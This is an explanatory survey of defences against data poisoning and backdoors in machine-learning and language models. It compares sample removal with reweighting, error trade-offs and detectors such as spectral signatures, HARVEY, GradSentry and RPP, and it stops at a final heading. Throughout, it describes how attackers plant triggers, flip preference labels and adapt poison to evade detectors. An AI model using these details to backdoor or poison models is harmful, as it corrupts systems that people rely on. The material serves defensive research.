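# Removing or down-weighting suspicious training samples: false positives and false negatives in defences against data poisoning

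## Suspicious training samples: remove them or reduce their weight

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training samples so that a machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker intends. The attack is practical because many developers cannot afford to collect and label all their own data, so they take some from outside sources. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. It also describes attacks outside the laboratory, including some in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

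A defender who suspects poisoning can rarely inspect every sample by hand, so they usually compute a suspicion score for each one, which should be higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones. The defender can then delete the samples with the highest scores and train on the rest, or keep every sample and reduce the influence of the suspicious ones. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) places these responses in separate families of defence, "training data sanitization" and "robust training" respectively. No score separates poisoned from clean samples perfectly, so both responses mishandle some samples, though in different ways.

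### How a poisoned sample changes a model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, in many small steps. For each sample, the training program computes a loss, which is large when the model's output is far from the label. It then computes the gradient of that loss, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. The program averages the gradients of many samples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. A poisoned sample's gradient has the same weight in this average as any other sample's.

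*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) treats this manipulation of gradients as the element common to all poisoning attacks. In its experiments, gradients on poisoned data were significantly larger than gradients on clean data and pointed in different directions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, add that poisoned images with a common trigger produce consistent gradients, while clean images and their gradients vary. Consistency matters because it makes the sum of the gradients larger. In an idealised case, a hundred gradients of length 1 add up to a vector of length 100 if they all point the same way, but only about 10 if they point in independent random directions.

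Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give a formula for the resulting shift. Suppose that poisoned samples make up a share ε of the data, so that the training loss is (1 − ε) times the clean loss plus ε times the poisoned loss. Let θ₀ be the parameters that training would reach on clean data alone. For small ε, the parameters move by approximately

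−ε H⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of the poisoned loss at θ₀ (the clean gradient is zero there) and H is the curvature of the clean loss. The shift is proportional to the share of poison. A given push also moves the parameters further in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat, because little there pulls them back. The damage to performance on clean data grows only with ε². These results assume smooth losses and a well-behaved clean optimum, and the language models that Halder and colleagues trained departed from them: the damage grew as a power of ε that was not a whole number.

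The harm done by poisoned samples also depends on the clean samples in the training data, so the share of poisoned samples is only a rough guide to it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on data that included 500 poisoned images, each showing a digit from 0 to 4 with a white corner patch and the false label 7. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier answered 7 in 9.8% of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. They suggest that, without the added images, the classifier can link the label 7 to the digits themselves, whereas the clean images contradict that link and leave the patch as the feature that predicts the label.

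### Backdoors, label flips and label noise

In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training samples and usually changes their labels to a target class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. It behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, distinguish "dirty-label" poisons, whose labels the attacker changes, from "clean-label" poisons, which keep plausible labels. A defender who looks only for wrong labels will miss clean-label poisons.

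A label-flip attack changes the labels of training samples but not the inputs, and it needs no trigger. Some attackers use it to lower a model's overall accuracy, which may take a large percentage of the data, according to NIST. Others use it to cause wrong answers on a few chosen inputs, for which several mislabelled samples can be enough.

Label noise consists of wrong labels that arise from error or chance. A single mislabelled sample may look the same whether it came from an attacker or an annotator's mistake, but the two sources distribute wrong labels differently over the dataset. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish noise from poisoning. Noise arises while the data are being generated, a random mechanism determines which samples it can affect, and the total is not fixed in advance. A poisoner can alter only a limited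 number of samples but may choose which ones.

Cinà and colleagues cite work showing that random label flips can do far less damage than the most harmful ones. Finding the worst possible set of flips is computationally intractable, but attackers can approximate it with heuristics. Good performance against random labelling errors therefore does not show that a defence can withstand a competent attacker. The defender also has to assume an attack budget K, the largest number of poisoned samples they believe the data to contain.

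### Flipped preferences in DPO

Labels can also be preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where an annotator has marked one answer as better. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on such pairs and then trains the language model to earn high reward. DPO skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs directly. The loss for one pair is −log σ(z), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and z measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's, compared with a fixed reference model. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the update is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way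 round.

A flipped pair reverses that push. Suppose the model has learned a pair well, so that σ(z) is 0.9 for the correct order. The correct label pushes with a strength of only 0.1, because there is little left to learn, while the flipped label pushes the other way with a strength of 0.9. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the fact that these two strengths always add up to 1. In the simplified "log-linear" models it analyses, a flip therefore changes a pair's gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current parameters. A defender can compute the size of that change for every pair before training, but it measures how much harm a flip could do and doesn't show whether anyone flipped the pair.

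### One formula for removal and reweighting

Both responses to a suspicious sample are settings of the same training loss. The defender gives each sample i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and trains the model to minimise

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) / Σ wᵢ

where ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss of sample i under parameters θ and both sums run over the whole dataset. If every weight is 1, this is the plain average of ordinary training. Removal is the case in which every weight is either 0 or 1: a sample with weight 0 drops out of both sums, and what remains is the average over the samples that the defender kept. The general name for dividing the data into a part treated as clean and a part treated as poisoned is hard partitioning. Soft reweighting uses the values in between, with weights that fall as suspicion rises. Yang and colleagues write their own soft defence in this form, with an adjustable setting that takes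 it from near-removal at one end to ordinary DPO at the other.

Each weight scales its sample's contribution to the gradient of this loss. Because the loss is divided by Σ wᵢ, only the relative weights matter. Giving every sample a weight of 0.3 would change nothing, because the factor cancels. Down-weighting therefore protects the model only if poisoned samples lose a larger share of their weight than clean ones do.

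The weighted poison count is the sum of the weights of all poisoned samples, and the weighted clean count is the same sum over clean samples. If 1% of a dataset is poison and a defence gives each poisoned sample a weight of 0.2 and each clean sample a weight of 1, the poisoned share of the total weight falls to about 0.2%. Under Halder and colleagues' approximation, the shift in the parameters shrinks about fivefold. The counts don't include the size of each gradient. A poisoned sample with a weight of 0.2 and a gradient five times the usual length moves the parameters as far as an ordinary sample at full weight.

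### False positives and false negatives

In defences against data poisoning, a false positive is a clean sample that the defence flags as poisoned, and a false negative is a poisoned sample that it fails to flag. Suppose that 200 of a dataset's 10,000 samples are poisoned, and that the defence has a poison recall of 90% (it flags 90% of the poisoned samples) and a clean false positive rate of 5% (it flags 5% of the clean ones).

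| | Flagged as poisoned | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sample | True positive: 180 | False negative: 20 |
| Clean sample | False positive: 490 | True negative: 9,310 |

Nearly three quarters of the flagged samples are clean, even though the defence catches most of the poisoned samples and wrongly flags only a small fraction of the clean ones. This happens because clean samples outnumber poisoned ones by 49 to 1 here.

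### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The table shows how well the defence sorts samples. Researchers report two further figures to measure how the trained model behaves. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. For a backdoor, this is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model gives the attacker's target label. This rate can be above zero even for a model without a backdoor, since ordinary mistakes sometimes produce the target label.

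A defence can easily do well on either clean accuracy or attack success rate alone. Deleting nearly all the training data will probably remove the backdoor but leave the model useless, and deleting nothing preserves both the accuracy and the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over ten attacks, an undefended network had a clean accuracy of 94.5% and an attack success rate of 94.5%. An existing defence, PDB, reduced attack success to 1.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 81.7%. Their own defence, which draws the backdoor into a side branch of the network and discards the branch after training, had a similar attack success rate of 0.4% but kept clean accuracy at 93.4%.

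Clean accuracy is a poor way to detect backdoors. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a simplified model of a backdoor attack exactly and finds that the change in clean accuracy is on the order of the square of the poisoned fraction, which is tiny when the fraction is small. In the experiments in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), label flipping visibly lowered ordinary test performance, while backdoor poisoning left most of it intact. Random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, had the best clean results on both datasets, yet backdoor attacks on them succeeded perfectly or almost perfectly in several settings.

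A real defender has less information than an experimenter. Measuring a backdoor's attack success rate requires the trigger, which the experimenter planted but the defender has never seen. Label flips meant to cause general damage are easier for the defender to measure, because the attacker's success is the drop in clean accuracy. Preference training often lacks a single correct answer, so Yang and colleagues instead measure how far a model's answer probabilities are from those of a model trained on the unattacked data.

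### Whole errors and partial errors

In the invented dataset, removal gives the 490 false positives no weight in training and the 20 false negatives full weight. The weighted count is therefore 20 poisoned samples and 9,310 clean ones.

If the defender instead keeps the flagged samples at a weight of 0.3, each false positive retains 30% of its influence, so the error is smaller than under removal. But the 180 poisoned samples that the defence caught also retain 30%, whereas removal would have eliminated their influence. The weighted clean count rises by 147, to 9,457, and the weighted poison count rises by 54, to 74. The poisoned share of the total weight is 2% without any defence, about 0.2% after removal and about 0.8% after reweighting. Reweighting can also reduce the influence of missed poison, but only if it lowers the weights of samples below the removal threshold, most of which are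 clean.

Yang and colleagues express the same trade-off as a sum. They take the gradient that the defended training uses on attacked data and subtract the gradient of ordinary training on the same data with every flipped label corrected. The difference is the sum of "clean defence bias", the error that the removal or reweighting would cause even if nobody had flipped a label, and "surviving attack bias", the effect of the flips that still carry weight. Their soft rule preserves more clean information than removal, but it does not always improve the worst case. The counts alone cannot show whether the exchange is worthwhile. In the invented dataset, that depends on how much 147 samples' worth of recovered clean data helps the model and how much 54 samples' worth of poison harms it.

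## Why no suspicion score separates clean from poisoned samples perfectly

In the invented dataset, the defence missed 20 of 200 poisoned samples and flagged 490 of 9,800 clean ones. Moving the threshold would reduce one error and increase the other, so only a better score could reduce both. How much the score can improve depends on the attack. For flipped preferences, a theorem gives a lower bound on the error. For backdoors, no such bound holds in general, but every score relies on some assumption about the data or the trigger, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

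### What the scores measure

Most suspicion scores are computed using a model that the defender has trained, at least briefly, on the suspect data. The simplest score is each sample's training loss.

Other scores use the model's internal representation. The intermediate layers of a neural network turn each input into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. Inputs that the network treats alike end up close together. If the poisoned samples form their own cluster, or lie far from the rest of their class, the defender can look for them with standard outlier detection methods. The choice of layer matters. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) cites work in which clean and poisoned samples differed markedly at one crucial layer.

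A defender can also check whether a sample's label agrees with the labels of its nearest neighbours. An image labelled "cat" is suspicious if its neighbours are mostly labelled "dog". This check works best for isolated errors. A hundred images with the same trigger and the same false label may be one another's nearest neighbours in a backdoored network's feature space, and the check would then miss them because their labels agree.

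### High loss and low loss

Mislabelled samples tend to have a high training loss, whereas backdoored samples tend to have a low one. Neural networks tend to learn simple, general patterns first and memorise the exceptions later. A wrong label usually contradicts the general pattern, so a mislabelled sample tends to have a high loss early in training. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of methods that use the "small-loss trick", which treats a certain number of the samples with the lowest loss as correctly labelled and trains on those.

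A trigger, by contrast, is a simple pattern, and it predicts the attacker's label in every sample that contains it. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the loss under nine backdoor attacks. In all nine, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). In six, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A defence based on this observation flags the samples with the lowest loss, which the small-loss trick would keep.

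Using the wrong rule can therefore increase the proportion of poisoned samples. Suppose a defender keeps the 8,000 samples with the lowest loss in the invented dataset, and all 200 poisoned samples are among them. The 2,000 discarded samples are all clean, so the poisoned share rises from 2% to 2.5%. Flagging both very low and very high losses would not solve the problem, because easy clean samples also have a low loss and difficult ones a high loss.

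Neither pattern holds for every sample. The curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* are averages, and some individual poisoned images kept a high loss. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, confirmed that models learn poisoned samples faster in most cases, but found exceptions for BadNets, an attack that stamps a fixed patch on images. In those cases the loss on poisoned samples was no lower than on clean ones, yet the backdoor still worked. The benchmark also found that the gap in learning speed shrinks as the attack becomes weaker or the poison rarer, which an attacker can exploit.

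For label noise, how well loss separates wrong labels from correct ones depends on which classes the errors confuse. Wrong labels spread evenly over all the classes mostly have higher losses than correct labels, but Song and colleagues show that the two loss distributions largely overlap when the errors fall between particular classes, as when annotators label dogs as cats.

How well loss identifies poisoned samples also depends on when in training it is measured, because a backdoor sample has a low loss only after the model has learned the backdoor, while a mislabelled sample has a high loss only until the model memorises it.

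### The least possible error for flipped preferences

For preference pairs, the scores of clean and poisoned samples overlap partly because annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, so an honest label sometimes goes against the majority view. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) calculates how much error this disagreement makes unavoidable.

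In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model of paired choices, which also underlies DPO, each pair of answers has a true margin d. Its sign shows which answer people tend to prefer, and its size shows how strongly. An annotator picks the generally preferred answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−|d|), which falls to one half when the margin is zero.

Now give the defender every advantage except a second opinion. They know the true margin of each pair exactly, they see one label per pair, and a flip is as likely as no flip. The best they can do is flag a pair when its label contradicts the sign of d. This rule fails in two situations. An honest annotator may have picked the less popular answer, which produces a false positive. Or the annotator picked the less popular answer and the attacker then flipped the label, so that it looks right, which produces a false negative. Each has the same probability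 given the pair's true state, and the least possible error is therefore

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

| True margin \|d\| | Annotators who pick the preferred answer | Least possible error | Expected errors in 10,000 such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 2,689 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 1,192 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 67 |

More computation or a cleverer score cannot lower these figures, because the single label is the only evidence about whether someone flipped it.

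Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder than classifying one pair. For large margins the error is close to e^−|d|, so the defender should expect about n·e^−|d| mistakes among n pairs with the same margin. That number falls to one when |d| equals the natural logarithm of n, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 pairs. Luo and colleagues prove that if every margin is at least (1 + ε) log n, for some fixed ε above zero, the chance of any mistake is at most n^−ε, which goes to zero as the dataset grows. But if a fixed share of the pairs have margins below some constant, the chance of sorting the whole dataset correctly goes to zero. With a margin of 5, the defender has a 51% chance of classifying 100 pairs without a mistake and a 0.1% chance with 1,000 pairs. A margin of 9.2 would mean that annotators agree 9,999 times out of 10,000, which seems unlikely when they are choosing between two competent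 answers.

Assuming equal odds overstates the total error when flips are rare, but rare flips are also harder to catch. Suppose an attacker has flipped 10% of the pairs. For any pair with a margin below about 2.2 (the logarithm of 9), a contradictory label is still more likely to be an honest disagreement than a flip. A defender trying to make the fewest mistakes would therefore never flag such a pair. Their error rate would be 10%, below the 11.9% in the table for a margin of 2, but they would miss every flip.

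The assumption that the defender knows the true margins is generous, because in practice the defender estimates them with a model trained on labels that the attacker may have flipped. If the attacker concentrates the flips on pairs with particular features, even a minority of flipped labels can pull the fitted model towards the attacker's preferences. Luo and colleagues point out that their method, which lowers the weight of pairs that the model contradicts, would then stay near the wrong solution.

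Undetectable flips can still be harmful. In Luo and colleagues' simplified model, the clear-cut pairs determine the direction of the learned preference and the close calls determine its strength, so flips among close calls bias the estimated strength. A defender who can pay for fresh, independent labels is not bound by this detection limit, because each new label adds evidence about the pair.

### Triggers and natural features

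Backdoors leave more evidence than isolated label flips because many poisoned samples share a trigger. But many clean samples also share features that predict a label. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is indistinguishable from such a feature without assumptions about the data.

In one experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat images and left the labels unchanged. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat". The hats worked as a trigger, although a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph with a correct label. In a second experiment, with a model trained on unaltered ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a test image was enough to make the model predict "tennis ball". The researchers also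 cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where antlers make a model more likely to predict "deer".

No suspicion score separates clean from poisoned samples perfectly because "poisoned" describes where a sample came from, while a score can use only what the dataset contains. For example, a photographer might happen to contribute a thousand pictures of cats in hats to a dataset, or an attacker might deliberately add the same pictures. The resulting datasets would be identical, so any score computed from them would be too. Flagging the pictures would therefore be a false positive in the photographer's case, and not flagging them would be a false negative in the attacker's.

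This argument applies to detection without assumptions, but real defenders make assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one needs and describe how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean samples lie apart in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can design poison that does not lie apart |
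| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A trigger such as a hat can violate the assumption and still look natural |
| Poisoned samples do not improve accuracy on clean data | Suitably built clean-label poisons can improve it |
| The features needed for good accuracy occur in more samples than the attacker can poison | Many useful features occur in only a few samples |

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one training sample with that feature changes the model's output on samples that have it. This assumption is harder for an attacker to evade than the others, because a backdoor works only if its trigger has a strong effect. A natural feature stronger than the trigger would itself make a better trigger.

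In one study, the suspicion scores of clean and poisoned samples overlapped even though 100,000 models were trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10 to estimate feature strength in each of eight attack settings. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, ranged from 74.4% to 95.5%. Perfect separation would give 100%, and guessing would give 50%. In the worst setting, the clean sample scored higher in about a quarter of such pairs.

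The assumption failed at first when 5% of the samples were poisoned. Random halves of the data contained so many triggers that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was essentially zero. Using smaller subsets, with 30% of the data, corrected this. The experimenters could see that something was wrong because they knew which samples were poisoned, but a defender would have had to guess.

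The defence was still effective against the attacks. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring samples, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 83% and 85% in every setting. But in most settings they removed 10% of the dataset. In some of these, only 1.5% of the dataset was poisoned, so at least 85% of the removed samples were clean.

### Rare and difficult clean samples

Some clean samples are more likely than others to be deleted. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding one photograph of it to the training data quickly improves accuracy on that breed. By this measure, the photograph resembles a poisoned sample.

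The other signals have the same weakness. The few photographs of a rare breed may have mostly other breeds as neighbours and lie far from the centre of their class. Song and colleagues report that filters based on nearest neighbours or outlier detection remove too many correctly labelled samples. A photograph that is hard to classify can keep a high loss for a long time even if its label is correct.

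Clean and poisoned samples are harder to tell apart when some classes are much larger than others. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined why existing detectors fail in this setting. Some detectors treat an unusually certain or unusually stable prediction as the sign of a trigger. Clean samples from small classes can produce such predictions naturally, and a model biased towards the largest class can give stable predictions for clean samples in general. One detector, SCALE-UP, checks whether the prediction stays the same when the defender amplifies an image's pixel values. On handwritten digits, SCALE-UP wrongly flagged 17.5% of clean samples when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 84.3% when it was a hundred times the size.

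A defender could try to correct for each of these effects, for instance by comparing samples only within their own class. But a small class has few samples, so the estimate of what is normal for that class is poor.

### Recovering the attacker's rule

A trigger can resemble a natural feature, but an attacker cannot generally hide it as securely as a cryptographic key. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that reach the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. The rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger, which Kaneko calls the "verifier", can be as simple as checking for one word, or it can depend on a secret that only the attacker knows.

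The proof relies on the fact that a backdoor attack teaches the model a rule. The attacker supplies inputs with labels that depend on the rule, and training produces a model that applies the rule to new inputs, so the training procedure is a learning algorithm for the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get a copy of the rule with the same error rates. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

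Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and secret rules about sequences of 16 whole numbers. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret coefficients. Accuracy then stayed at about 50% for both sides, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

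The result depends on demanding assumptions. The defender needs full access to the model and its inputs. The attacker must not have tailored the poisoned inputs to the rule in ways that ordinary inputs would not show, which excludes some clean-label attacks. Most importantly, the defender needs a representative set of inputs already labelled as containing the trigger or not, which someone scoring training samples to find the triggers does not have.

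Kaneko therefore treats obtaining such examples as the remaining barrier, and tried to get around it by using an existing method to search the backdoored model for likely triggers and taking the labels from the model's own responses. For triggers that required several strings to appear together, this worked for up to eight strings, though it usually needed somewhat more data than correct labels would have. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 samples.

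A recovered rule would still make mistakes. One of the published attacks that Kaneko reproduced used a particular sentence structure as its trigger. The backdoored models gave the attacker's response to 84% of inputs with the trigger and 12% of inputs without it. A recovered rule with the same error rates would miss 32 of the 200 poisoned samples in the invented dataset and flag 1,176 of the 9,800 clean ones.

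Even a perfect copy would identify samples that contain the trigger, and not all of these are poisoned. The rule "contains a hat" finds every cat to which the attacker added a hat and also every cat that was wearing one when photographed. Kaneko's theorem is therefore compatible with the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues. The theorem also does not help detect isolated label flips that follow no learnable rule.

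### Certified detection

A certificate that a detector will catch every poisoned sample of a certain kind would more directly counter the claim that errors are inevitable. Lin and colleagues present randomized probability perturbation (RPP) as the first such certified detector for training samples.

RPP relies on the observation that a trigger often keeps working when slight noise is added to the image, while predictions for clean images are more easily disturbed. The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. They then add random noise to each image several times (three in most of the experiments) and each time record the largest change in any class probability. The score is the average of these changes, and a low score is suspicious. To choose the threshold, the defender computes the same score for a small set of images known to be clean.

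This last step limits false positives. With 100 known clean images and a chosen error level of 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of their scores. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions among them, so the chance that it falls at or below the threshold is 6 in 101. Lin and colleagues state the general bound as α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen error level and n is the number of known clean images. Here the bound is 6%, which still allows an average of up to 588 false positives among the 9,800 clean samples in the invented dataset.

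The measured rates were often higher. Against a patch trigger on four image datasets, the clean false positive rate at this setting ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%, depending on the dataset and the class sizes. The bound held in a separate test where all the clean images came from one held-out pool. Part of the difference probably comes from the calibration images having different class proportions from the suspect data. When Lin and colleagues matched the proportions on CIFAR-10, the range fell from 5.9–29.6% to 3.0–12.4%. Another possible cause is that the preliminary model has trained on the suspect images but not on the calibration images, which could make its predictions for the suspect images more stable.

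The certificate against missed poison is weaker than it looks. According to the theorem, RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned image if the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the model's probability for the attacker's class when the trigger is present, and q is an upper bound on the probability of that class for the noisy image without the trigger. ζ is an upper bound on the poisoned image's score, which Lin and colleagues set to the detection threshold. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

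The proof, however, runs in the opposite direction, starting from a poisoned image whose score is no higher than ζ and deriving that the trigger must be at least this large. Under the theorem's other assumptions, RPP will therefore miss a poisoned image whose trigger is smaller, but the proof does not show that a trigger of that size is enough for detection.

The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Against the patch trigger, RPP caught between 84.5% and 100% of the poisoned samples across the four datasets. These figures depend on a preliminary model that has already learned the backdoor and on calibration images that the attacker has not touched. Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method, uses a fainter trigger and compensates by poisoning 10% of the data. On CIFAR-10 with equal class sizes, RPP still caught 99.7% of the poisoned samples.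 When the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, it caught 46.5% and wrongly flagged 23% of the clean samples.

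## Removing flagged samples: where to cut and what errors follow

A suspicion score ranks the samples, but the defender must still decide how many to remove. Removing too few leaves poison in the data however good the ranking is, while removing too many discards clean samples even when every poisoned sample is at the top. Defenders rarely know how many samples are poisoned, so they either fix the number in advance or try to infer it from the data.

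### Removing a fixed fraction

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018) introduced an early removal method that researchers still use as a baseline. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and collects its internal representation of every sample. Within each class, they subtract the average representation and use singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the samples vary most. A sample's score is the square of its component along that direction. Poisoned samples that all differ from the clean ones in the same way shift this direction towards that difference and so get high scores.

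The defender then deletes 1.5 times as many samples as the assumed budget K, to catch poisoned samples that rank slightly below some clean ones. On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify more than 90% of test images containing the trigger. The method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned images, which brought the misclassification rate to within 1% of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

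The extra deletions remove clean samples by design. With K, the assumed maximum number of poisoned samples, set to 250, the defender deletes 375 images from a class of 5,000, and at least 125 of them are clean. A defender who doesn't know which class the attacker chose has to repeat this in all ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean, about 7% of the clean data. The true number of poisoned samples may also be far below K. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack on models of program code succeeded completely, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

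Removing many samples doesn't help if the defence ranks them wrongly. DBD treats half the dataset as suspicious and trusts the labels in the other half. If 10% of the data is poisoned, the suspicious half must contain at least 44% of the clean samples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) measured what share of the poisoned samples that half contained. On CIFAR-10, with a standard ResNet-18 network, the share averaged 60% over six attacks, compared with 50% expected for a random half. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it was below 5% for every attack. For the five attacks that poisoned 10% of Tiny ImageNet, this left the trusted half 19% to 20% poisoned, about twice the original share.

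### Training a model to recognise the backdoor

Zhao and Wressnegger propose HARVEY, a defence that first strengthens the backdoor. They argue that learning a backdoor is easier than learning the real task, so a model that specialises in the backdoor should identify poisoned samples more reliably than a model of clean data identifies clean ones.

The score is the "reverse cross-entropy" loss of this specialised model,

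C · (1 − p(y | x))

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label and C is a constant. A low value is suspicious. Ordinary cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, but this one always lies between 0 and C, so the defender can cut at C/2. That amounts to flagging every sample whose label the model considers more likely than not. The procedure has four stages:

1. The defender trains an ordinary model on all the data for 20 epochs and provisionally treats the half with the lowest loss as poisoned.
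2. They train a new model on this half and make it unlearn the other half by raising its loss there. They then score the whole dataset again, cut at C/2 and use the lowest-scoring half of the flagged samples for the next round. After 20 rounds the model knows the backdoor well and the real task badly.
3. By now the model also flags most clean images of the attacker's target class. The defender rescores the flagged samples with the model from the first round, which still knows something of the real task, and returns those with a high loss to the clean set.
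4. They delete what is still flagged and train the final model on the rest.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, HARVEY flagged between 98.5% and 100% of the poisoned samples across the six attacks. Between 56% and 75% of the samples it flagged were poisoned, which implies that it also flagged about 3% to 9% of the clean samples. The defence reduced average attack success from almost 100% to 0.85%, with clean accuracy at 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a defence. When Zhao and Wressnegger used ordinary cross-entropy with a fixed threshold instead, the defence still removed the backdoor but deleted more clean samples. Clean accuracy under WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, fell from 93.6% to 84.1%.

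HARVEY relies on the assumption that the backdoor is the easiest thing in the dataset to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested it against an attacker who tries to break this assumption by filling part of the dataset with copies of one clean image, which are also easy to learn. Attack success stayed below 3%, but the defence flagged more clean samples in some settings, and clean accuracy fell to 88–92%. Part of this loss occurred because the copies had replaced other clean images.

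### Cutting at a gap in the scores

If the scores of clean and poisoned samples form two separate groups, the defender can set a cutoff between them without knowing how many samples are poisoned. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models fine-tuned on question-and-answer data.

Their score describes the shape of each sample's gradient. The gradient for the model's output layer is a large matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it acts in different directions. The defender computes the 16 largest, divides each by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and calculates the normalised entropy

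H = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

H is close to 0 if one direction dominates and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Poisoned samples tend to have a higher H. The proposed explanation is that they train the model on both the ordinary task and the attacker's response, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

The defender draws a smooth curve through the histogram of scores and cuts at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If the curve has no clear pair of peaks, the defender cuts at 0.7.

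Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on the language model Llama-2-7B with four datasets, four attacks and 10% of the samples poisoned. It caught every poisoned sample in all 16 settings, and attack success fell to zero. They report false positives only indirectly, through the F1 score, which combines poison recall with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. On WebQA, a set of questions from web searches, F1 was between 70% and 73%. Given perfect recall, this means the filter flagged roughly 8% to 10% of clean samples. On the other three datasets, it flagged about 0.6% or fewer. The rate is higher on WebQA because its clean samples have a wider range of entropies and overlap more with the poisoned ones.

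When the datasets contained no poison, GradSentry still removed 10.6% of the WebQA samples and less than 1% of each of the other datasets. Two older filters that group samples into clusters did worse. GraCeFul removed 48% of WebQA, and CUBE removed 43% of CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clustering may force samples into an abnormal group even if the whole dataset is clean.

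Recall also stayed at 100% when the researchers varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%, and when an attacker who knew the method added ordinary sentences to the questions and put part of the correct answer before the malicious text. But all the attacks in the main tests trained the model to add the same phrase with a malicious link, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method detects poison that changes an answer more subtly.

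*ProtegoFed* (2026) describes a filter for federated fine-tuning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. In one difficult setting on WebQA, the filter had a recall of 99.1% and an F1 score of 79.1%, so about a third of the samples it flagged were clean.

### Comparing samples with verified examples

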